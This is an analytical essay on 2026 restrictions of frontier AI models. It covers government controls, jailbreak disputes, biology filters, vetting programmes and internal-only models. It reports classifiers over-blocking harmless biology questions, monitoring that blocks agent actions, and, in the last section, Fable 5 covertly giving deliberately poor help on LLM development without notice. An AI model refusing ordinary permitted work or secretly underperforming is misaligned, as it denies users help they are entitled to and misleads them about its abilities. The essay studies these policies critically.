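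Anthropic fixed the weakness anyway with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produced more false positives. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, its customers lost useful help for almost no gain in safety, and the classifier's main benefit was helping to get Fable back on sale.

The dispute was harder to settle because developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed a severity scale partly to address this. Amazon's finding would score very low on it for capability gain, since a much weaker model could do the same work. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to cripple a power grid, and to set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A shared scale might have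 shortened the June dispute, but the companies drafting it sell or host the models it would cover, and no government has to follow it.

### Approved customers

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, and said only a small group of partners could use it for now. The administration had asked for this limit. Officials approved each customer individually, about 20 in total, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Next Web (2026).

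OpenAI complied because it thought doing so was the quickest way to a wider release. But it objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI also gave its own reason for releasing Sol in phases. It was unsure what people might do by combining the model with other tools, even though Sol was better at finding flaws than at carrying out whole attacks and did not reach the company's Critical threshold.

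Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. The set included over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

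| Model | Period of government limits | Who could use it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 to 30 June | No customers | Back on general sale on 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | From 12 June | No customers until 26 June, then over 100 US organisations | Formal controls ended on 30 June, but only US organisations had access on 9 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June to 9 July | About 20 approved customers | General release on 9 July |

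The less filtered model therefore came back five days before the filtered one. This order is consistent with officials trusting a list of known customers more than a classifier, though it seems backwards if safety depends on the filters.

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, which implies that Anthropic's changes had reduced those risks. Anthropic had agreed to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing for joint research. Officials still influenced which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

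Bove adds that Anthropic had a commercial reason to make peace. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors would worry that the government could switch off its best product at any time.

### State control and the cost of waiting

A developer that delays a release alone loses customers to competitors that don't. Suppose two companies each have a dangerous model ready, and either would lose $500 million by waiting a month while the other sold. If both had to wait, neither could take the other's customers, and each might lose only $100 million in postponed sales. A rule that binds both companies therefore makes waiting much cheaper, even if neither would have chosen to wait alone.

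The government's first intervention, however, stopped Anthropic's two best models while OpenAI went on selling GPT-5.5. Officials reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models of comparable hacking ability. Fable was unavailable for 19 days. If it would have added 5% to 20% to Anthropic's revenue, the shutdown cost the company roughly $120 million to $480 million in sales. Two weeks after stopping Anthropic's models, officials limited Sol, so OpenAI bore some of the same burden, but by then Anthropic's had almost ended. Neither intervention applied to Chinese developers. Stamos said this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the administration wanted to beat China.

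Some critics suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating the directive. But OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to accept limits on Sol, which is some evidence against the suspicion.

Sacks blamed Anthropic's own warnings. He said Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", which alarmed everyone. Sacks accepted that there was some truth in the warning. Anthropic had also said on 2 June that no developer's safeguards were good enough yet, and officials who believed this had reason to be wary of a sale one week later.

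But if frank warnings bring a shutdown, developers will give fewer of them. Suppose that reporting a weakness carries a 10% chance of a shutdown costing $300 million. The expected cost of reporting is then $30 million, and a company that cares only about money will report only if it expects silence to cost more. The June order set no penalty for silence. Outside researchers may also hesitate to report a minor jailbreak if doing so could take a product away from millions of people.

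On the government's account, however, Anthropic was punished for refusing to act when asked, not for disclosing anything. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If that is right, a developer can safely warn officials as long as it also does what they ask. In that case, officials have great power over releases without having to prove their case to anyone. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to review the June letter before it went out. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, described the approach as "No law. No process. No oversight", as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports.

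### A voluntary framework that nobody may read

On 4 August officials discussed the framework that the June order had called for with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and other companies at the White House. They did not plan to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. What outsiders know of the terms comes from people familiar with the discussions and from other press reports, which Nolan (2026) summarises in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*:

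- It covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, though one person familiar with the briefing said officials had clearly defined neither condition.
- A developer may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees have only limited access to it.

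Thirty days is a sixth of a six-month lead over rivals, and the limit on employees is a further burden because developers use their best models for their own work. A company would therefore have good reason to decline, if it believed it could. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

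The secrecy also undermines the main commercial advantage of a common rule. A company can wait without fear of losing customers only if it knows its rivals must wait too, and it cannot easily check this when the government publishes neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Chinese developers can therefore release open-weight models while American companies wait for a review, although the US government worries most about those models. But smaller American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

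### The power to block a release

Two days before the directive, Anthropic had asked for a different kind of state control. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government legal authority to "block or deter" the release of a model that posed catastrophic risks, with fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal also made independent testing compulsory. It would apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. When the directive came, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process.

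On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes when the bill would let the government block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need to persuade a federal court.

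According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

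Under these rules, the government would almost certainly have failed to stop Fable 5 in June on the evidence now public. A few flaws that much weaker models could also find fall far short of showing that a billion-dollar attack is imminent. But the government might also have struggled to stop an unfiltered release of Mythos Preview in April, which Anthropic considered too dangerous. Before a release, it is hard to show that a particular catastrophe is imminent, because that depends on what unknown users will do with the model.

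Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The draft would require outside evaluators to check models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they examined. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) that Anthropic defended the draft as containing "sensible policies" but agreed to rewrite the wording on state laws.

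Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that an unpredictable government has already targeted once. He quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than concerned with making sure the government can enforce rules against everybody. Requiring a court order would make it safer for a developer to admit that its model is dangerous, since an official could no longer withdraw the model with a letter. It would do much less for a developer that wants to wait before releasing a model, because most reasons for caution fall well short of an imminent catastrophe, and in those cases its rivals could go on selling.

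## June to December 2026: biology research withheld against demand from scientists

Anthropic loosened its filters on hacking requests in September, and by October individual security researchers could apply for a less filtered Mythos-class model. In November, however, Anthropic still limited its best model's biology research skills to vetted users.

Anthropic's June 2026 block on Fable 5 covered biologists' everyday work, whereas its 2025 filters had blocked only help with weapons. The 2026 block is therefore a harder test of whether a developer can withhold one capability and still sell the rest.

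### Why a list of weapons questions was not enough

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

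A narrow filter suits the lower threshold because novices need help with every step, including the incriminating ones, so a classifier that looks for those steps has a good chance of catching them. A team of trained biologists can do the incriminating work itself and ask the model only about difficult research problems, which may look the same as problems in drug development. Anthropic told customers in June that it was worried about well-resourced attackers of this kind and that its older, narrower filters were no longer enough, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Enhanced Scientific Research* (2026).

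Legitimate medicine often starts from dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom.

In the system card for the June models, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers and might already replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

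Anthropic was most worried by the result of a crop-protection exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with general microbiologists beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

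Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the evidence is limited. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also used the model, so the exercise could not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Anthropic also tested the model on the shells of viruses. Many gene therapies use a harmless virus called AAV to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Researchers alter its outer shell to make it a better carrier, but some altered shells fail to assemble. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model had to estimate how likely each variant was to form a working shell, and Anthropic compared its predictions with those of AI systems built specifically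 for proteins.

Anthropic regarded the model's skill at this task as useful for gene therapy but dangerous if misused, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. A list of forbidden weapons questions would not have covered the task, because it involves a harmless virus and an ordinary medical purpose.

Other results were more reassuring. In a separate trial, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe, and reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in all of them. Experts complained that the model preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, and that it recovered poorly when they pointed out mistakes. They also found that it helped most when its user already knew a lot. Anthropic was now worried about experts, so the 2025 trial in which novices gained little from AI in the laboratory is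 not very reassuring.

### Almost everything blocked

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Launching with a broad filter made commercial sense. Anthropic produced a better one 59 days after the launch, and a delay of that length, nearly as long as the restriction on Mythos Preview in the spring, could have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Biologists were no worse off than under a full delay, since they would not have had Fable in June either way. But once everyone else could buy the model, Anthropic had less commercial reason to improve the filter quickly.

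The rerouting drew a quick backlash from AI researchers, pharmaphorum reported. The Verge found that the filter blocked basic biology questions. The Next Web's "Access versus catastrophe" describes the over-blocking as a running joke and reports that harmless requests stopped some users' sessions mid-task. One observer joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made" even after Anthropic narrowed the filter.

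IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the filter could also react to material the user had not typed, such as a connected file or a search result. After a switch, the conversation stayed on the Opus model until the user changed it back, so a long analysis could contain work by two models. IntuitionLabs, which advises life-science companies on AI, recommended that researchers record which model produced each answer, or turn off automatic switching so that a blocked request paused the conversation instead.

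### The August change

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Staff had consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research.

Anthropic reported that the new filter triggered about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products than the old one. Fable could now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms, help students and give doctors more support with clinical work.

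It still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In September Anthropic described the same 85% as a fall in wrongly flagged questions about elementary biology and medicine. By that description, the figure does not measure any change for researchers, whose questions Anthropic still meant to block.

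IntuitionLabs also gives the fall in fallbacks of every kind, including those for cybersecurity.

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Implied share caused by biology before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, the chat service | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork, for office work | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code, for programming | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Platform, for companies' own software | 7% | 8% |

The last column assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% in every product and that nothing else changed. If so, biology had caused about four-fifths of the interruptions in the chat service and very few in companies' own software. Another possible explanation for the 7% is that companies building biology software on Claude ask mostly professional questions, which the new filter still blocks. Either way, the change mainly helped people using the chat and office products, where blocking a question about a blood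 test was most embarrassing for Anthropic.

### What the protein results are worth

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. A company developing such a medicine may start by designing candidate *binders*, molecules that stick to the target protein, and then pay a laboratory to make and test them. The *hit rate* is the share of candidates that stick, and the *affinity* is how tightly they stick. A drug with a high affinity can work at a lower dose.

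Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports laboratory tests of binders that two of the company's models designed for 15 targets. The models ran existing protein-design software for one or two days with almost no human help. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Two weeks later, Anthropic published results for Mythos 5.1 on 12 targets.

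| Designer | Who could use the model | Hit rate | Designs to test for ten binders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical campaign | – | 10–15% | 67–100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anyone | 22.6% | about 44 |
| Mythos Preview, all targets together | Approved partners | 26.7% | about 38 |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | Approved partners | 35.1% | about 28 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Approved partners | nearly 50% | about 20 |

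The last column, calculated by simple division, shows why a drug company would want the restricted model. The company would need to test about 20 designs, instead of 44 with a model already on general sale or 80 at the middle of the typical range. The sets of targets differed, so part of the gap between the models may come from easier targets.

Mythos 5.1's best binders for three targets also bound ten times more tightly than the best entries in Adaptyv Bio's public competitions. But for one of the three, according to a footnote, a human entrant who aimed at a different part of the protein had done about as well as Claude.

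Anthropic notes that small binders of the kind tested in August are not a standard type of drug, and that finding a good one is only the first step toward a medicine. It could not explain why Mythos Preview failed against TNFα, a target of several major drugs, when the cheaper and publicly available Opus 4.8 succeeded.

By November the restricted model had very little advantage left in this area. On a later binder-design test, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for the cheaper Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users in September, scored lower, at 79.1%.

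The filters no longer made much difference to scientists outside biology. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less filtered Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

At the June launch, Anthropic had promised biologists a trusted-access programme. On 27 August, eleven weeks later, it said it had enrolled the first participants but did not say how many. It named the scheme the Life Sciences Verification Program and said on 1 September that it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. A few days later, IntuitionLabs still described the scheme as an invitation-only trial. By late November, life-science researchers could apply.

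The programme gives approved professionals a Mythos model with biology safeguards designed for research and development. The other safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, stay on. The programme is somewhat narrower than the June plan, which was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards altogether. Classifiers still limit what approved users may ask, but the limit is different.

Anthropic later extended the programme to its Opus and Sonnet models, so approved users can also use those models with looser biology safeguards. The extension fits the protein results, because once Opus 5.5 could design binders almost as well as Mythos, Anthropic had little reason to vet people for Mythos but sell Opus 5.5 without restriction.

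The US government helped develop the programme and enrol its first members. At the September launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad. Officials could improve the vetting because they may know more than Anthropic about foreign weapons programmes and suspicious institutions. Their involvement also means that a foreign laboratory's access may depend on American policy as well as its own safety record.

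IntuitionLabs noted that, as of September, Anthropic had described the vetting only in general terms. Security professionals got much more detail about their own programme in October.

### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI had started selling a restricted biology model before Fable existed. It announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other biological research, on 16 April in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). At first, OpenAI offered it only to qualified business customers in the United States. Early users included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life-science products, said the limits were meant to allow as much use as possible while reducing the chance of misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*.

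OpenAI required applicants to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. On its *Request access* form, it also asked for controls against misuse by insiders, a named person responsible for safety, and security systems as good as a large company's. The person applying had to show a government ID.

On 11 September, 148 days after the launch, OpenAI ended the research preview and opened Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. It dropped the geographical limit but continued to vet organisations. Published prices took effect on 5 October.

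Anthropic built one very strong general model and blocked biology on the version it sold to the public. OpenAI sold its general models with their own biology safeguards and made a separate product, Rosalind, for biologists. OpenAI avoided much of the anger that Anthropic faced, because nobody had bought Rosalind for general use and then found biology missing. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards still hindered researchers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services, acknowledges that the safeguards "can create high friction" for some people doing beneficial work.

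Rosalind was not clearly weaker than Mythos 5. Both companies used a test by Dyno Therapeutics in which the model studies a set of RNA sequences, predicts how well others will work and designs new ones. Compared with Dyno's 57 human experts, the best of ten Rosalind attempts ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on design. Mythos 5's average over eight attempts was above the 90th percentile on prediction and above the 75th on design. A model's best score is usually higher than its average, so these figures do not show which model was better, but they suggest that OpenAI's approved customers had a strong research model about two months before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.

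### Which scientists got what

| Group | What they could use by late November | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, students and doctors | Fable for most everyday questions | Answers to some harmless questions near the forbidden area |
| Large drug companies | Rosalind and Mythos, if approved | Unvetted access |
| University laboratories | Free or cheap Claude subscriptions, with Opus for biology | Fable for biology research, and Mythos without separate approval |
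| Small biotechnology firms | Opus, and the right to apply for the restricted models | Often, the staff and controls that vetting requires |
| Researchers outside the United States | Rosalind, through an eligible organisation | Assured access to Mythos, which had started with US organisations |

Anthropic met most of the demand from people who wanted to understand biology, but little of the demand from professional biologists. It tried to make up for this by subsidizing researchers' use of Claude. In August it offered academic and nonprofit laboratories 10,000 places on Claude subscriptions for a year. Standard places were free, and places with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. Researchers could also apply for up to $50,000 of credits per project.

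But biologists and chemists on these subscriptions could use only Opus for their work. The separate credit scheme does not provide unreleased models either. Anthropic says this is to keep a free programme with many applicants manageable. The scheme had mostly supported biologists until August, when Anthropic began to look for projects in other sciences. By then, Anthropic's best model was open to most of those sciences but not to biology.

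Small companies face a different difficulty, because any fixed cost of vetting favours large applicants. A large drug company already has a compliance department, access controls and someone responsible for safety, all of which a firm of five people would have to create. The cost of doing so is much the same however many scientists use the model. A hypothetical $100,000 of staff time would come to $50,000 per scientist for two users and $50 for two thousand.

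Small laboratories might not have been able to repeat Anthropic's protein experiment even with access, because each two-day session could use up to 12,500 hours of time on Nvidia H100 chips, on top of the cost of Claude. They can still benefit from work that Anthropic shares. Anthropic published the designs and data from the August experiment. It also had Mythos 5.1 rewrite seven open-source biology models to run up to 2.5 times as fast, and planned to release the faster versions, which it estimated would cut computing costs by 30–60% on some large analyses. Sharing finished work carries less risk than sharing the model, but it means that Anthropic chooses the problems.

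Companies approved to use Mythos are also subject to the 30-day data rule by default. For now, eligible customers in the cybersecurity programme can keep an existing exemption, but Anthropic mentions no exemption for life scientists. A drug company's unpublished molecules are among its most valuable secrets, so the rule may put some firms off.

They may be warier because Anthropic has entered their business. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that the company had its own laboratory. In October Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and its own drug programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. These announcements don't suggest that Anthropic has refused access to a competitor. But Anthropic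 now develops drugs while helping to decide which other drug developers may use its best model, and it would be easier to trust if it published the criteria and the number of applications it rejects.

### Is the line in the right place?

The case for Anthropic's block starts with the argument that wrongly helping a weapons team could do far more harm than wrongly stopping a drug researcher. A researcher stopped by the classifier loses time and gets an answer from Opus, but many people could die if the classifier let a weapons team get help. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

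Some scientists also favour restrictions, though not necessarily this one. Axios reports that more than 100 have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. Removing such data would limit what a model learns, so developers might not need to vet its users so closely. However, the data is hard to remove well, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss.

The disagreement depends on how much the block slows research, how much damage a biological catastrophe would do, and how much the block lowers the chance of one. For example, if the block slows research by an amount worth $2 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the block must lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points to be worth having. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, 0.02 percentage points is enough. Nobody has good estimates for any of these quantities.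 Anthropic thinks the catastrophic risk from new weapons is low, though higher than with any earlier model.

Scientists who object have good arguments. The people most likely to pass vetting work for large institutions, but good ideas also come from small ones. Anthropic's decision about the higher threshold rests on limited evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold but found that the decision depended too heavily on the subjective judgments of a few experts. A better test could show more danger or less, so this criticism does not by itself support either side.

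The block may not stop the attackers Anthropic has most in mind. In its June system card, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the model, though it did not think that states were making this a priority. A classifier on Fable would not stop such a state. The block still makes sense against capable groups that could hire biologists but could not break into Anthropic, but these are a smaller set than Anthropic's references to state weapons programmes suggest.

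The filters are also imperfect against ordinary users. IntuitionLabs reports that the safeguards refused 94.2% of the dangerous prompts in a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. An attacker who needs many answers would still meet frequent refusals and might be noticed, so the safeguards protect better than one would infer from the refusal rate alone.

Much of the dispute depends on how much more capable the blocked model is than the one biologists can already use. The larger the gap, the more scientists lose by waiting for vetted access, and the more the block protects the public. A scientist could cite Opus 4.8's 22.6% hit rate in protein design as evidence that Anthropic is withholding only a modest improvement, though that would also mean scientists lose little by waiting. Protein design is only one skill, and the gap may be wider in the areas where Anthropic thinks Mythos could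 replace an expert.

The gap also narrows as Anthropic's cheaper models improve. Anthropic could then let everyone use the older capabilities and keep only the newest for vetted scientists, or it could restrict more of its products. It has begun to do the second by bringing Opus and Sonnet into the verification programme. If it continues, more biologists will need approval for models they might once have bought without it, so the speed and fairness of the vetting will matter more than how Anthropic words its filter.

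## Models that developers use themselves and do not sell

A developer can profit from a model that it does not sell. If the model helps the company's own researchers finish the next one sooner, the time gained may be worth more than the lost sales. Commercial pressure therefore does not always lead developers to release their best model. Internal use is the only way of withholding a model that can be profitable without any customers.

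### What to do with a chip

A developer can use a model and sell it at the same time, but it cannot give the same hour of chip time to both. It can use that hour to answer customers' requests, or to run experiments that bring the next model forward. The chips cost the same either way, so research is the better use if:

days gained × value of each day gained > revenue forgone

Suppose a month's use of a group of chips could either earn $30 million from customers or, if spent on research, bring the next model's launch forward by two days. Research is the better use if launching a day earlier is worth more than $15 million. Selling Mythos Preview to everyone might have added $6.4 million to $25.5 million a day to Anthropic's revenue. That range includes $15 million, so either use could be worth more.

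Selling access to a new model is a better use of a developer's chips than research when the company needs cash, when a rival is about to overtake the model and end its best sales period, or when more chips would not speed up research much. Research is the better use when the model makes staff much faster and customers are content with an older one. Even a developer with plenty of chips has a reason not to sell, because rivals could use the new model to build their own or copy it through distillation.

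Anthropic has used most of its computing for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Those customers paid $16.3 billion, or more than $5 for each dollar of computing used to serve them. For 2025, Epoch AI puts spending on computing at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Revenue that year was $4.5 billion, or about $1.70 for each dollar of computing used to serve customers. The figures for the two years come from different sources, but they suggest that using chips for research now costs Anthropic far more in lost sales than it did in 2025.

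Anthropic evidently expects a lot from its next models. However, the $5 it earned per dollar spent on serving customers is an average, and one more dollar might have earned much less.

### How much Claude speeds up Anthropic's research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task, roughly, when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

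IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated how much of its internal AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI had done. The estimate therefore depends on Claude's judgment of its own contribution. It also measures who does the work, and gives little indication of how much faster the work goes.

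METR examined the speed from inside Anthropic between August and October. According to Globaia's summary of the review, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. If that means 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8. That agrees with Anthropic's August risk report, which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

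In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. But people can write code faster and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger than it had observed.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that conversion. Its author guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast, and therefore doubts that the real gain was already fourfold. METR's estimate for the autumn fits Redwood's conversion better, unless the gain to staff had grown nearly tenfold in the meantime. If Redwood is right, a fairly modest improvement in an internal model can be worth a great deal to its developer.

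AI help with research does not take up many chips. In one week of July, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A company could therefore get much of the benefit of internal use and still have chips left to run the model for customers. A company that has the chips but does not sell the model is probably worried about misuse or helping its rivals.

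### What unreleased models have done

Outsiders usually learn about an internal model from its results. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal reasoning model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as vzocca describes in *A Discovery by Accident?*

An internal Anthropic model refuted two central assumptions of computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero, and the usual method takes time proportional to *n*². The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the usual method takes time proportional to *n*³. Researchers had assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and had used this to argue that many other problems were also hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and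 Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

An Anthropic employee who had been using the model to study open problems in the theory of cryptography asked it to check and improve some constructions. The model instead found the new algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. This output would have cost $800 at the launch price of Fable 5. In September, Anthropic showed the algorithm to the two authors under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified and strengthened it, but they had only the public version of Claude for their own work.

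The internal model may not have been very far ahead of the public ones. Vassilevska Williams and a student had tried a similar approach years earlier and abandoned it. After the paper appeared, she gave their unpublished notes and the relevant older papers to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Each reached the essential result with two prompts, in roughly an hour. Without the notes, neither model could take the first step in three attempts. On this problem, the internal model's advantage was that it found the right approach by itself.

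On 26 October, Anthropic and OpenAI separately announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the core discovery to ten days earlier. The result has no near-term use, because Anthropic's method beats trying every possibility only for problems with more than 10^10000 variables. But if two companies can reach the same result in the same month, neither has the long, exclusive lead that would make secrecy most valuable.

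### The cryptography findings

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies would not publish these findings. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards were unaffected.

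They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published attacks that Mythos Preview had helped find on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so publishing the methods could help attackers before everyone has switched away from it. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but the companies have kept the dates secret too, so outsiders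 cannot work out how long they had such capable models before saying so.

A model kept in-house can still be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to stop them from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic's staff already run AI agents under automated monitoring. IT之家 reports that in August this system blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000.

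### Hidden limits on building AI

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it tried to keep customers from using one of the skills its own researchers value most. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would give weaker help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing specialised chips.

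Unlike the limits on hacking and biology, these involved no fallback and no notice to the user. Anthropic said it might make the model's answers less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it worked, or applying a small amount of extra training. A customer could receive a deliberately poor answer and think it was the best Fable could do.

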